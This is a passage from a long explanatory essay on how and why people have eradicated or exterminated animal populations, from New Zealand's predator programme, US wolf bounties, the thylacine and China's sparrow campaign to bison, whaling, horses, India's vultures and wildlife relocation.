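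The programme met two of its seven goals for 2025, according to a review by the Department of Conservation. It suppressed predators on at least another million hectares of the mainland, bringing the total to more than 2.5 million by June 2025, and it developed effective methods for farmland. The goals it missed were mostly about removing the last animals or finding new ways to do so. Predators remain on some uninhabited offshore islands, partly because staff have concentrated on the largest, Auckland Island. Workers cleared rats, possums and the stoat family from Wellington's Miramar Peninsula but not from the whole city. Early assessments suggest that a project in South Westland has cleared at least 20,000 hectares without fences, and independent checks are under way.

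The strategy calls such results *elimination*, meaning all the resident animals are gone, but newcomers still arrive and staff catch them before they breed. This falls short of eradication in Bomford and O'Brien's sense because the work at the boundary never ends. The department says it needs cheaper methods and better ways to defend cleared land before it can expand across the country. In May 2025, eighteen projects covered 757,000 hectares, or about 3% of New Zealand, according to RNZ's *Predator Free 2050* (2025).

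Genetic tools and fertility control are still at the research stage. The old goal for 2025 was a breakthrough that could eradicate at least one small predator from the mainland. The new goal for 2030 is to identify a feasible "proof of concept" for a technique that uses neither poison nor traps. Under the strategy's timeline, New Zealanders would still be discussing the possible use of genetic tools in the 2040s.

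Public money has been modest for a project of this size. In 2025 the government decided to close the state company that funded large projects and research, and to move its work into the department. Gillies, a journalist for The Detail, reported that this would save about NZ$12 million. New Zealand Government's *$10m to accelerate predator free in Auckland Tāmaki Makaurau* (2026) announced NZ$10 million over five years for the country's largest city and the islands around it. This adds to other funding, but the five-year total is about what it cost to remove one species from uninhabited Santiago.

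### Whether cheaper killing has led to more eradication

New poisons have probably led to more eradication attempts on islands. The number of attempts grew quickly from the 1980s, when managers took up new rodent poisons, and in the 1990s helicopters began spreading bait over larger islands. Conservationists also became more interested in saving island species during these decades, so poison may not explain the whole increase. But 95% of the successful rat eradications used poison, and many of them would hardly have been possible with traps alone.

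The number of attempts per year peaked in the mid-2000s, although the tools kept improving. The area treated each year continued to grow as managers moved on to larger islands and more inhabited ones. Some countries may also have been running out of easy islands. Carrion and colleagues concluded from the Galápagos that, for some species, bureaucracy, financing, political will and the approval of the people affected had replaced island size as the main obstacles.

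Cheaper killing can even weaken the case for eradication, because it also makes continuing control cheaper. In the Santiago calculation, suppose a new method cut the cost of holding the herd at 1,000 from $200 to $50 a goat but didn't help find the last ones. At a discount rate of 3%, the present value of the cost of controlling the herd forever would then be $1.25 million, half the cost of eradication, and a manager who had planned to eradicate the goats would have a financial reason to keep controlling them instead. Tools that find survivors or keep newcomers out strengthen the case for eradication. New Zealand has so far made more progress on cheaper killing than on these tools, which is probably why it suppresses predators on millions of hectares but has eliminated them from so few.

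## Government campaigns against wolves and other predators

Eradication has a poor record on continents, but Americans removed the grey wolf from nearly all of the lower 48 states without setting out to eliminate it. In *Wolves in Relation to Stock, Game, and the National Forest Reserves*, a federal bulletin for ranchers and forest rangers, Bailey (1907) did not expect complete extermination on the western range in the near future and hoped only to limit the damage wolves did. Control went much further than that, and by 1950 only a small population survived, in Minnesota and Michigan.

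### Bounties and poison

Massachusetts and Virginia began paying for dead wolves in the early 1630s. Over the next three centuries, legislatures in every region of the lower 48 states put bounties on wild animals, according to *Property in Wolves* (Whiteley, 2023), a legal history of these laws. A bounty law promised a fixed payment to anyone who brought in proof of a kill, usually the scalp or head. In 1720 Virginia paid 200 pounds of tobacco for each wolf. Officials commonly made hunters swear where they had killed the animal, then destroyed its ears or scalp so that nobody could claim the bounty twice.

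Whiteley argues that these laws determined what land was used for. When early legislators gave a reason, it was protecting livestock. Virginia complained that wolves obstructed the raising of cattle, sheep and hogs, and Wisconsin acted in 1865 to protect its wool growers. The bounties helped stock owners by making taxpayers pay part of the cost of protecting herds, which made grazing cheaper. They also helped by removing large predators, which made land less valuable to anyone who wanted to use it wild, for instance as a private game park. Some of the laws were hard to end once they took effect. In New Mexico Territory, a hundred taxpayers could petition a bounty into force in their county, but their neighbours had no obvious way to end it. Twenty states still had wolf bounties in 1970.

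Poison was cheaper than bounties. One South Dakota cattle company spent $400 on it over three years and killed 80 to 100 wolves and at least 200 coyotes, at less than $1.50 an animal. In Yellowstone National Park, freelance hunters were lacing carcasses with strychnine by 1877, according to PBS's *Wolf Wars*. In 1880 the park's superintendent reported that the hunters had nearly exterminated its wolves and coyotes for their hides. The poisoned carcasses also killed eagles, ravens, foxes and bears.

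Even so, wolves persisted across the ranching country. Hunters had destroyed the buffalo that wolves used to eat, but ranchers had replaced them with an even greater number of cattle. Between 1895 and 1906, Wyoming paid $67,866 in state bounties on 20,819 wolves. These totals exclude one year in which the state did not count wolves separately. Bailey found no evidence in these records of a marked fall in the number of wolves.

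### Why officials preferred salaried hunters

A hunter who lives on bounties has a reason to keep some wolves alive. Bailey heard men boast that they knew where the dens were and were letting the pups grow up because adults brought a higher bounty. A shepherd in Montana told him that wolves howled around the camp every night and killed some sheep, but he had left them alone because there was no bounty at the time. Hunters went wherever the bounty was highest, and when they cleared one district, wolves from the next soon repopulated it.

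States could seldom afford to keep bounties high for more than a few months, and high bounties attracted fraud. Bailey quotes T. S. Palmer, who reviewed the bounty laws for the Department of Agriculture in 1896 and found that Virginia had to offer bounties for more than two hundred years to get rid of its wolves. In 1894 New Hampshire's treasurer noticed that four or five towns were claiming bounties on a great many bears. He warned that if the other 234 towns proved as good at "breeding wild animals for the State market", the state would have to raise nearly $2 million in tax to pay them.

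A salaried hunter gains nothing by sparing pups, and his employer can keep him searching for the last wolf even when no bounty would make the search worthwhile. A. F. Averill, a federal inspector of predator control in Oregon and Washington, argued for salaries in a 1917 newspaper article, which Binus (2005) describes. He worked for the Bureau of Biological Survey, a branch of the Department of Agriculture that began in 1885 as a research office. Its staff mapped where species lived and worked out which ones helped or harmed farmers.

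Stockmen drew the Survey into killing wolves. They complained that federal land was a breeding ground for them, and in 1906 the Forest Service asked the Survey for help. The Survey sent Bailey, one of its naturalists, to Wyoming and New Mexico, and his bulletin the following year was largely a manual for trapping and poisoning wolves and finding their dens. In 1915 Congress gave the Survey authority to employ hunters. According to Binus, a federal tax on each head of livestock paid for the work, with matching money from counties and states. *The Conflicted Mission of the United States Bureau of Biological Survey, 1885-1940* (Mastroni 2012) reviews historians who describe a close alliance in which western stockmen pressed Congress to fund the programme. Salaried hunters no longer had a reason to spare wolves, but the Survey's budget now depended on stockmen who wanted the wolves killed.

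The U.S. Department of Agriculture press release *Government Hunters Kill Many Predatory Animals* gives kill totals for the first six years, to 1921. The last column of the table multiplies each total by the damage the department attributed to an average animal.

| Animal | Killed, 1915–21 | Damage claimed per animal | Implied damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coyotes | 133,604 | $50 | $6.7 million |
| Wolves | 3,630 | $1,000 | $3.6 million |
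| Bobcats and lynxes | 17,842 | $50 | $0.9 million |
| Mountain lions | 668 | $1,000 | $0.7 million |
| Bears | 406 | $500 (stock-killers only) | $0.2 million at most |

The count covers only scalps, and the department thought that including animals killed by poison might double it. Wolves made up about 2% of the total. Wyoming alone had paid bounties on nearly six times as many wolves before the federal hunters started work, so the hunters were probably finishing off a population that others had already reduced, which is the late, expensive stage when bounties work worst.

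Yellowstone lost its last wolf in 1926, even though it was a national park. Conservationists of the time wanted to save bison and other animals that people valued for meat or fur, but not predators. By the late 1930s some states also justified wolf bounties as a way to protect game. In Wyoming, at least, there was little evidence that wolves threatened game. Bailey found fresh elk tracks all around one den there, and the nearest cattle and horses were eight miles away, but the wolves' droppings contained cattle and horse hair. In the northern forests, where snow was deep and farmers kept their stock indoors, wolves did kill many deer. Wolves did not return to Yellowstone until 1995, under the Endangered Species Act.

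### The damage claimed and the damage counted

Bailey conceded that the number of cattle killed by wolves "can not be determined". Ranchers found few fresh carcasses, and a missing calf might have been killed by a mountain lion or stolen. The figure of $1,000 a year for each wolf came from a rough estimate in New Mexico. Bailey judged from his own observations and from talking to ranchers that four wolves there were each killing an animal every three days, or about a hundred a year. He valued every animal killed as a calf, at $10 a head. In 1921 the department was using the same $1,000 as the average for wolves across the West.

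Bailey's own notes can be used to check the New Mexico rate of one kill every three days. He estimated that Wyoming's upper Green River Valley had about forty adult wolves, which at that rate would kill some 1,200 cattle in three months. Members of the local stockmen's association counted the cattle killed by wolves around two settlements in the valley from April to June 1905, and found 30. They covered only part of the valley and must have missed many carcasses, but it is hard to believe that they missed 97% of the kills.

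Stockmen's estimates for whole states were even less careful. The manager of one cattle company put Wyoming's losses at $1 million a year. State bounties on wolves cost about $6,000 a year, less than 1% of that. Counties, associations and ranchers added considerably more, bringing the total to as much as $46 for a female with pups in the Green River Valley. Killing wolves was well worth the money even at these higher prices if the claimed losses were roughly right, and it could have been worth it if losses were only a tenth as large. Bryant Brooks, later Wyoming's governor, paid $10 each for 50 wolves on his ranch in one year and considered it a good investment, although the bounty cleared the range only temporarily.

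Ranchers had alternatives to killing wolves. Wolves rarely attacked sheep that had a herder and dogs with them. Bailey also recommended a wolf-proof fence of woven and barbed wire for winter feeding grounds and small pastures, at 50 to 75 cents a rod (about five metres). A mile of it cost $160 to $240, the price of 16 to 24 calves, and he thought such a fence often cost less than the stock lost in one season. But nobody could fence the open range, and ranchers who grazed cattle there unattended had to accept losses or get rid of the wolves.

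### Why the coyote survived

Federal hunters killed about 37 coyotes for every wolf, yet coyotes survived the campaign and, Whiteley notes, may have extended their range. In fiscal year 1921, hunters killed 594 wolves and 24,258 coyotes, compared with annual averages of about 600 and 22,000 over the previous five years. Both totals seemed steady, so they gave no indication that only coyotes could sustain such losses.

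Coyotes fared better than wolves partly because the bounties on them were lower. At the turn of the century Texas paid a tenth as much for a coyote as for a wolf, and in 1907 Kansas paid a fifth as much, so private hunters had less reason to pursue coyotes once they became scarce in a district. Coyotes also eat mice, rabbits and carrion, and can do well where people have replaced the large prey that wolves need. Like the goats on Raoul Island, they tend to breed faster when hunters thin them out.

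Killing wolves probably helped coyotes. After wolves returned to Yellowstone, coyote density fell and more young pronghorn, which coyotes eat, survived. So the Survey's hunters were removing one of the coyote's main enemies while trying to get rid of the coyote. By the department's figures, coyotes did more total damage than wolves, but its estimate of the damage averted by killing a wolf did not account for the extra coyotes.

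### The thylacine

Tasmania's sheep farmers waged a similar campaign against the thylacine, a striped marsupial predator about the size of a dog. The National Museum of Australia's *Extinction of thylacine* puts the population at about 5,000 when Europeans arrived. The Van Diemen's Land Company, which ran sheep on a large estate called Woolnorth, offered bounties in 1830 and 1839. Haygarth's *James Grant turns tail, or Woolnorth tigers run rampant in the mind* recounts that in 1858 a Woolnorth tenant blamed thylacines because the flock had not grown in six years. In the same decade, 15 people with 20 dogs hunted kangaroos on the property.

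Dogs were probably a larger problem than thylacines. The museum attributes most stock losses in Tasmania to feral dogs and bad management, and the University of Tasmania's *Natural Phenomenon* notes that some settlers admitted as much at the time. The price of wool fell in the 1880s, and sheep ventures collapsed. According to Times Higher Education, the rural lobby forced a government bounty through the Tasmanian parliament, contrary to all the available statistics on sheep farming. From 1888 the government paid £1 for an adult thylacine and ten shillings for a juvenile. Hunters claimed bounties on 2,207 animals over 21 years, but on only one in 1909, the scheme's last year.

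The bounty alone may not explain the thylacine's extinction. It accounts for about 105 animals a year, or 2% of a population of 5,000, a loss most mammals could replace. Either there were far fewer than 5,000 left by 1888, or something else was killing them too. Farmers had cleared land, and hunters killed some thylacines without claiming the bounty. Captive thylacines suffered outbreaks of an illness like distemper, but *To Lose Both Would Look Like Carelessness* (McCallum and Jones, 2006) finds little hard evidence that disease caused the extinction. *Limited Genetic Diversity Preceded Extinction of the Tasmanian Tiger* adds that the species already had little genetic variation, which may have left it more vulnerable.

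Tasmania gave the thylacine full legal protection on 10 July 1936, and the last known thylacine died in a Hobart zoo 59 days later. By the time of European settlement, thylacines lived only in Tasmania, so losing them there meant extinction. Americans had been at least as determined to get rid of the wolf, but wolves also lived in Canada and Alaska, so the species survived.

### China's campaign against sparrows

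Ranchers who got rid of wolves lost fewer cattle, but the Chinese government's campaign to exterminate sparrows, which was meant to increase the harvest, probably reduced it. Mao Zedong heard from farmers in 1955 that sparrows ate grain, and put them on a list of four pests to eliminate, with rats, flies and mosquitoes. Scientists had supposedly worked out that each sparrow ate 4.5 kilograms of grain a year, according to Down To Earth's *World Sparrow Day 2025* (2025). But sparrows feed their young largely on insects, including crop pests. The biologist Zhu Xi warned Mao that Frederick the Great of Prussia had tried to eliminate sparrows in 1744, suffered outbreaks of pests and had to import new birds.

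Mao went ahead in 1958. Millions of people smashed nests and eggs, shot birds with slingshots, and beat pots and pans to keep sparrows in the air until they dropped from exhaustion. The government eventually claimed two billion kills. VoxDev's *The Four Pests campaign and China's Great Famine* (2026) explains that researchers doubt this figure because local officials had reasons to exaggerate. Insects spread in 1959, scientists protested again, and in 1960 Mao replaced sparrows on the list with bedbugs. By then China was in a famine that killed between 16.5 and 45 million people from 1959 to 1961.

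Historians had long suspected that the sparrow campaign contributed to the famine, but the famine had many causes, including forced collectivisation and excessive grain seizures. In *Campaigning for Extinction*, Frank, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the effect of killing the sparrows. Nobody had counted the birds before the campaign, so the economists used modern sightings and data on climate and soil to estimate how well each county suited sparrows. They then compared changes in harvests between counties, using records that local experts had compiled decades later, when nobody had a reason to inflate them. If, in an invented example, harvests fell by 20% where few sparrows could have lived and by 28% where many could, the method would attribute the extra eight percentage points to the loss of the birds. This assumes that harvests in the two groups of counties would otherwise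 have changed alike, and before 1958 they had followed broadly similar paths.

For each standard deviation (a typical difference between counties) in suitability for sparrows, rice output fell by a further 5.3% and wheat by 8.7%. Sweet potatoes, which grow underground and are less exposed to locusts, did better in counties that suited sparrows, though partly because farmers there planted more of them. Frank and colleagues attribute 27 million tons of lost rice and wheat to the campaign, about a fifth of the total shortfall during the famine. That is roughly nine million tons a year, about what two billion sparrows would have eaten at 4.5 kilograms each. If both figures are roughly right, China lost about as much grain because of the campaign as Mao had hoped to save.

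The deaths are harder to establish. Frank and colleagues estimate 1.95 million, or 6.5% of the famine's total. In 1960, the worst year, a county one standard deviation more suitable for sparrows had 3.3 more deaths per thousand people, against an average death rate of 33.9. When the economists pooled 1958 to 1961 using the same measure of suitability, they could not distinguish the effect from zero, but they did find an effect when they compared the more suitable half of counties with the less suitable half. Far fewer people would also have died from the loss of grain under a different government. Officials expected better harvests where the sparrows were gone, so they took more grain from those counties.

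The study also models the house sparrow, although Down To Earth identifies the campaign's target as the tree sparrow. Provinces with higher suitability scores tended to report killing more sparrows, but the two are only loosely related. No good records of insect numbers exist to confirm the last step. The harvest losses are therefore fairly well supported, but the figure of two million deaths is much less certain.

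### What drove the campaigns

Hatred, a popular explanation for the campaign against wolves, explains its cruelty better than its timing. In 1814 the naturalist John James Audubon watched a farmer maim wolves trapped in a pit and set dogs on them, and both men enjoyed it, though the farmer had also lost nearly all his sheep. Whiteley found that the preambles to the bounty laws were about livestock and didn't mention monsters or superstition, but this is weak evidence of motive, since legislators prefer to give respectable reasons. Americans had despised wolves for centuries before Congress hired anyone to kill them, but by 1915 stockmen had gained more influence in Washington. In China, hostility toward sparrows seems to have followed the decision to kill them. Mao condemned them for eating grain, and a poem from the campaign then called them criminals of thousands of years' standing.

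Ranchers wanted wolves gone, and were willing to spend their own money on it, because their losses were real. The interests of a small organised group better explain why the public paid as well, and why Tasmania targeted the thylacine rather than the feral dog. Each stockman stood to gain a good deal from a public campaign, while the cost to each taxpayer was slight and few people would miss the animals. Stockmen also supplied most of the figures for the damage, and had good reason to make them large. Whiteley adds that many American voters saw raising livestock as part of their identity, so they may not have regarded the bounties as a favour to anyone.

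A government can make this kind of mistake without pressure from a lobby, as Mao did with his campaign against sparrows. He counted the grain that sparrows ate but ignored the insects they ate, and the people who knew better could not stop him. He reversed the policy within about two years because insects attacked China's own crops. American scientists began to criticise the killing of predators in the mid-1920s, but ranchers saw no losses from it, and the Survey carried on.

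## Extinction that nobody intended

Campaigns like those against wolves and sparrows account for few of the species that people have wiped out. According to *Circling the drain*, a review of the extinction crisis, biologists have recorded slightly fewer than 700 vertebrate species as extinct or extinct in the wild over the last 520 years. Many other species, especially small invertebrates, have probably disappeared without anyone noticing. The thylacine and the Falkland Islands wolf died out partly because sheep farmers wanted them dead, but most of the other recorded species died out because people cleared their habitat, hunted them for food or money, or brought in rats and cats that ate them.

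### Land, harvest and the weight of wild mammals

In *The direct drivers of recent global anthropogenic biodiversity loss*, Jaureguiberry, Titeux and colleagues (2022) ranked five causes of recent biodiversity loss by combining the results of 154 studies that had each compared at least two of them. Changes in the use of land and sea came first overall, mainly because of the spread of crops and livestock. Direct exploitation, which includes fishing, logging and hunting, came second, but the gap between the two was not statistically significant. Pollution was third, ahead of climate change and invasive species. At sea, exploitation came first and climate change second.

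The ranking shows which causes usually do more damage, but not what share of the damage each one does. Nearly 30% of the individual comparisons contradicted it. It also has no separate category for extermination, so a campaign to shoot wolves would presumably count as hunting. Half of the data series began after 1983, too late to cover most of the campaigns against predators. Still, the two leading causes are mostly things people do to feed themselves or earn a living. Crops and livestock now take up more than a third of the world's land surface, according to IPBES, an intergovernmental body that assesses the state of nature. The Wildlife Society's *Climate change becoming main driver of global biodiversity declines* reports a projection that climate change may overtake land use as the main cause by mid-century.

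Counts of extinct species leave out much of the loss, because a common species can lose millions of animals and still survive (Daily Maverick, 2025). Researchers at the Weizmann Institute in Israel therefore estimated the total weight, or biomass, of the world's mammals since 1850. The table combines figures from the institute's *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025), Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) and Scientific American's *All of Humanity Weighs Six Times as Much as All Wild Mammals*.

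| Mammals | Biomass around 1850 (million tonnes) | Biomass today (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Wild, at sea | 130 | 40 |
| Wild, on land | 50 | 22 |
| Humans, livestock and pets | 200 | about 1,100 |

Humans now make up 36% of mammal biomass, livestock and pets 59%, and wild mammals 5%. In 1850 wild mammals weighed nearly as much as people and their animals combined. About three quarters of the decline in wild mammal biomass since then happened at sea, so clearing land for farms did not cause it. Industrial whaling in the middle of the twentieth century caused most of the loss at sea, but no species of great whale has died out.

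Estimates of the total weight of wild land mammals are uncertain, because researchers have population totals for only about 6% of the species and must estimate the rest with a model. Critics who used local population densities estimated 55 million tonnes for just 158 species. In *Reply to Santini et al*, Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) object that about 85% of that weight comes from ten species, and that the method gives populations far above what most scientists accept. Even if the critics are right about those 158 species, wild mammals would make up only about 8% of the total weight of all mammals.

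### When an owner would destroy the stock

The owner of a wild population may profit most by killing every animal and putting the money elsewhere. Colin Clark, a Canadian mathematician, showed this in *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species* (1973) by treating the population as an investment and asking when extinction would be the best choice for an owner who cared only about profit. Ownership therefore does not always give someone a reason to look after the animals, though people often blame overhunting on the lack of an owner.

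The simplest case ignores the cost of hunting and assumes that the price of an animal never changes. Let *x* be the number of animals, *K* the number the habitat can support, and *r* the yearly growth rate when animals are scarce and have plenty of food. The population then grows each year by

*rx*(1 − *x*/*K*).

A population grows slowly when there are few animals to breed or when the habitat is nearly full. It grows fastest at half of *K*.

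The owner can sell one more animal now and invest the money at the discount rate, δ, or leave it to breed. Leaving it raises the population's yearly growth by *r*(1 − 2*x*/*K*), which is the slope of the growth curve. If that is more than δ, the animal earns more alive. If it is less, the owner gains by selling. The best stock is the one at which the two returns are equal:

*r*(1 − 2*x*/*K*) = δ, which gives *x* = (*K*/2)(1 − δ/*r*).

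An owner with a discount rate δ of zero keeps the stock at half of *K*, which gives the largest catch that can go on forever. As δ rises, the most profitable stock shrinks, and it reaches zero when δ equals *r*. Above that rate, even a population growing at its fastest earns the owner less than money in the bank.

Suppose that an ocean can support 100,000 whales and that their growth rate is 5%. At a discount rate of 2%, the most profitable stock is 50,000 × (1 − 0.4), or 30,000 whales, and the owner can catch 1,050 a year indefinitely. That yearly catch is worth 52,500 whales today, more than the owner would get by killing all 30,000. At 6%, the formula gives minus 10,000, which means that the owner would profit most by killing them all, because the same yearly catch would be worth only 17,500 whales today.

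Slow-breeding animals are the ones at risk. Feral goats can increase by 75% a year, so wiping out a herd that somebody wanted to harvest would not be profitable at any ordinary discount rate. Great whales and elephants increase by only a few per cent a year. Many companies expect a higher return than that, so they can make more money by killing all the animals and investing the proceeds than by harvesting them sustainably.

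Hunting costs usually make the owner keep more animals. The last whales are hard to find, just as the last goats on Santiago were, and every whale left in the sea makes the others cheaper to catch. Let *p* be the price of a whale, *c*(*x*) the cost of catching one when *x* remain, and *G*(*x*) the yearly growth. The condition for the best stock becomes

*r*(1 − 2*x*/*K*) − *c*′(*x*)*G*(*x*)/(*p* − *c*(*x*)) = δ.

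Here *c*′(*x*) is the change in cost from having one more whale. It is negative, so the new term adds to the return from leaving a whale alive.

As an invented example, suppose the cost of catching a whale doubles whenever the population halves, and equals the whale's sale price when 10,000 remain. The owner with a 2% discount rate then keeps 40,000 whales instead of 30,000. The owner with a 6% rate, who would have killed them all, keeps about 22,000. An owner wipes out the population only if even the last animal sells for more than it costs to catch and the discount rate is far enough above the growth rate.

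Economists have disagreed about how often those conditions hold. In *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction. Comment on Smith*, Sinn (1982) showed that a well-known argument that society could do best by harvesting a slow-growing species to extinction depended on unusual assumptions about harvesting. Under more standard assumptions, even a very slow-growing species should survive. Kompas, Hilborn and Grafton applied similar reasoning to real fisheries in *The Economics of Overexploitation Revisited*. They found that the most profitable stock was often larger than the one that gives the biggest catch, because fish are cheaper to catch when they are plentiful.

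Some populations cannot recover once they fall below a certain size, for instance because the survivors fail to find mates. Cropper (1988), in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, found that if such a population starts out small enough, a profit-maximising owner will drive it to extinction whatever the discount rate. An owner who would have conserved a large population may therefore destroy a badly depleted one.

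Rising costs also do little to protect a rare animal that hunters meet while looking for a common one. Whalers went to the Antarctic for fin whales, and that catch covered the cost of the voyage, but they still shot any blue whales they came across.

### Open access and the American bison

Under open access, no hunter gains by leaving animals to breed, so each compares only today's price with today's cost, and the growth rate hardly matters. Hunting continues until price and cost are equal. In the invented example, that leaves 10,000 whales at any discount rate, but it would leave none if hunting cost almost nothing.

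The American bison nearly went extinct. Taylor (2011), in *Buffalo Hunt*, puts the population at 25 to 30 million in the sixteenth century. Over more than a hundred years, settlers reduced it by roughly half by farming the land and hunting for food. In about 1870, 10 to 15 million bison still lived on the Great Plains, where farms covered less than 1% of the land. By the late 1880s, fewer than 100 wild bison remained there.

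The economist Scott Taylor traces the sudden collapse to a new tanning method in Europe. Thick winter coats could be sold as robes, but nobody had a cheap way to turn ordinary bison hides into leather until tanners in England and Germany found one in 1870 or 1871. The leather was tough enough for boot soles and for the belts that drove factory machines, and a bison that had been worth little more than its meat was now worth about $3 to a hunter. Most hunters left the meat to rot. Taylor estimates that a crew of four could take in $4,500 a month from hides, while the same men would have earned about $200 in other jobs.

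Bison hunters received between $2 and $3 a hide throughout the slaughter, so falling prices never pushed them to quit, as usually happens to some sellers when a small market is flooded. Bison hides could replace cattle hides, and even in 1875, the peak year, they made up only 3 to 4% of world hide exports. The price did not rise as the herds disappeared, either, so it gave no warning that bison were running out.

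Nobody kept records of the kill, so Taylor estimated it from trade statistics. He took total American hide exports and subtracted the number that probably came from cattle. That left about six million hides between 1871 and 1883, which implies almost nine million dead bison once wasted animals are included. He then looked for the hides in European imports. While hunters were destroying the southern herd, the American share of raw hides imported by Britain and France rose by nearly five percentage points, from almost nothing. Canada, which had no industry tanning bison hides, showed no similar jump. The evidence for the smaller northern herd is weaker, because the rise during its destruction was not statistically significant.

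Clark's model suggests that an owner would have behaved very differently. Taylor uses a growth rate of 20% for bison, which is high for such a large animal. With that rate and a discount rate of 10%, the owner of a range that could support 15 million bison would, under the simple formula, keep 3.75 million and kill about 560,000 a year. The formula leaves out what the land could have earned from cattle or wheat, which might have led the owner to keep fewer. But the high value of future hides would have been a strong reason not to kill every animal within a decade. A few ranchers did capture and breed bison, and almost all of today's bison descend from five such herds.

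The bison also shows that officials can welcome an extinction they did not plan. Hunters killed the animals for their hides, and the government chose not to stop them. Columbus Delano, the secretary of the interior, wrote in 1873 that he "would not seriously regret" the bison's disappearance, because it would make Native Americans depend on farming. The following year Congress passed a bill to protect female bison on federal land from everyone except Native hunters, but President Grant let it die without signing it. Historians have found no order to exterminate the herds, and the killings by soldiers that they have documented involved tens or hundreds of animals at a time.

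The government could have tried to limit the bison hunt, as it already limited the killing of fur seals in Alaska to 100,000 a year. Policing hunters across the plains would have been much harder, but Taylor points out that most hides left through a few ports, where officials could have taxed them.

Taylor also argues that the slaughter required the tanning discovery. This is convincing as an explanation of how fast bison collapsed in the United States, but they could disappear without the discovery. In Canada, Native and Métis hunters supplied robes and dried meat to the fur trade, and the smaller Canadian herd was gone by 1879, before the American hide hunters moved north.

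### Whalers who agreed to stop

Whales were even harder to protect than bison, because they breed slowly and no single government controlled the high seas. A country that kept its own ships in port would only have left more whales for the others. In 1946 the whaling nations signed a convention that set up the International Whaling Commission, through which they could limit the catch together.

For years the limits were too high and badly designed. The commission set the Antarctic quota in "blue whale units", with one blue whale equal to two fin whales or six sei whales. A ship could fill its share with any of these species, so the quota gave no special protection to the rarest. The commission tightened its rules in the 1960s and voted in 1982 to suspend commercial whaling, starting in 1986.

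The moratorium shows that users can end open access by agreeing to binding limits, but it was a fairly easy test. By 1982 most members no longer had whaling fleets, and cheaper oils had replaced whale oil in most of its uses, so they gave up little by voting for it. Countries that still wanted to hunt could avoid the ban. Norway lodged an objection and hunts commercially today, and Japan left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

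The Weizmann Institute of Science notes that whales have recovered only partly since then, and the growth formula explains why. The ban has been in force for 40 years. At 5% a year, a population reduced to 10% of what the sea can support needs about 44 years to reach 50%, and one reduced to 1% needs about 92 years.

### Working horses after the motor vehicle

Hunters destroyed bison and whales because the animals were valuable, whereas horses declined because they were no longer useful once tractors and trucks took over their work. By the Department of Agriculture's count, the United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million in 1960.

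England had gone through the same change earlier. In *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), the economic historian Gregory Clark puts the number of working horses there at 3.25 million in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924. He observes that horses could always have undercut the new machines at a low enough price, but that this price would not have covered their feed. An owner loses money on an animal whose work is worth less than its keep, even if it works as well as it ever did.

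The American horse population fell by an average of about 5% a year. Horses often live for more than 20 years, so owners could have caused a decline of that size just by breeding far fewer foals. Many also sold their horses for slaughter, and canned horse meat became a common dog food in the 1920s. The decline didn't require a campaign against horses, and few owners thought about the total number of horses when they bought a tractor.

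Americans now keep horses mostly for recreation, shows and racing. The American Horse Council, an industry group, put the population at about 6.7 million in 2023. Heavy farm breeds did much worse because they had been bred for work that no longer existed. Breeders registered only nine Suffolk Punch foals in 1966, and the breed survives mainly because enthusiasts took an interest in it.

### India's vultures

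People in India killed vultures by accident while the birds were still useful to them. The country had tens of millions of vultures in the 1980s. Most Hindus do not eat beef, so farmers left dead cattle in the open, where a flock of vultures could strip a carcass in under an hour.

In the 1990s, farmers began treating sick cattle with newly available cheap versions of the painkiller diclofenac. Vultures that fed on cattle treated shortly before death were likely to die of kidney failure. The white-rumped vulture, once the most common vulture species, declined by 99.9% between 1992 and 2007. Biologists calculated that lethal doses in fewer than one carcass in a hundred were enough to cause this collapse, because many birds share each carcass and a vulture raises at most one chick a year. Nobody identified the cause until 2004, when most of the birds were already dead.

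The economists Eyal Frank and Anant Sudarshan estimated how this affected people. As in the study of China's sparrows, which Frank also worked on, they compared districts that had suited vultures with districts that had not. Death rates in the vulture districts rose by more than 4% relative to the others. That amounts to about 100,000 extra deaths a year between 2000 and 2005, or half a million in total.

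The likely explanation is that rotting carcasses polluted water and fed stray dogs, which spread rabies. Frank and Sudarshan found that rabies vaccine sales rose and water quality worsened in the affected districts, although these data are patchier than the death records. Something else could have raised death rates there at the same time, but that is less likely because the two groups of districts had followed similar trends before the vultures died.

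Diclofenac had given farmers a cheap painkiller, and a safe substitute, meloxicam, turned out to be available. India banned diclofenac for use in animals in 2006, after tests showed that meloxicam did not harm vultures. Some vets kept using vials of diclofenac meant for people, and vulture numbers are still far below what they were.

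## Relocation and what becomes of the animals moved

People who want to get rid of a dangerous animal without killing it often ask officials to move it. In September 2026, Kenyan vets moved a bull elephant that kept breaking through fences to eat crops (Adhiambo, 2026, *'Fence-breaker' elephant bull moved to Tsavo after farm raids*). Asian countries relocate hundreds of elephants a year, and agencies elsewhere move bears, wolves, leopards and crocodiles. Colombia could not find anyone abroad to take its hippos, but moves within a country are easier to arrange.

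The results of relocating animals are often unknown. Massei, Quy and colleagues (2010), in *Can translocations be used to mitigate human–wildlife conflicts?*, reviewed the research on wild mammals and found that biologists had rarely followed the animals after release. Very few studies reported whether the conflict had ended, or for how long.

### How a move works

Catching the right animal is hard. Elephants in Sri Lanka mostly raid crops at night, and a capture team may arrive weeks later, when the raider has left. For *Problem-Elephant Translocation* (2012), Fernando, Leimgruber and colleagues tracked twelve males that officials had relocated as problem elephants. They suspected that two were the wrong elephants, because neither raided crops after the move.

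The team then sedates the animal and transports it. An elephant needs a crane and a flatbed truck, and about 6% of the elephants that Sri Lanka relocates die during capture or on the road. Big cats can travel awake in crates. *Financial Costs of Large Carnivore Translocations* (Weise, Stratford and van Vuuren, 2014) describes moving 23 cheetahs, six leopards and a brown hyena in Namibia. Vets anaesthetised each animal to examine it and fit a collar, while the team looked for a release site with suitable prey and little risk of conflict with farmers. Some animals, including orphaned cubs, spent more than a year in captivity first. Five cheetahs became used to people during that time, and none survived long in the wild. People shot four, and a hyena killed the fifth.

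At the site, the team either opens the crate at once (a hard release) or keeps the animal in an enclosure for days or months so it can adjust (a soft release). Thomas, van der Merwe and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the performance of conservation translocations in large carnivores across the world*, found that 82% of soft releases succeeded, against 60% of hard ones. In Namibia soft releases did slightly worse, at 40% against 47%, but the soft-release group included all five tame cheetahs. Of the other five soft-released animals with known outcomes, four succeeded. Soft release costs more but probably helps, though nobody has assigned animals to the two methods at random.

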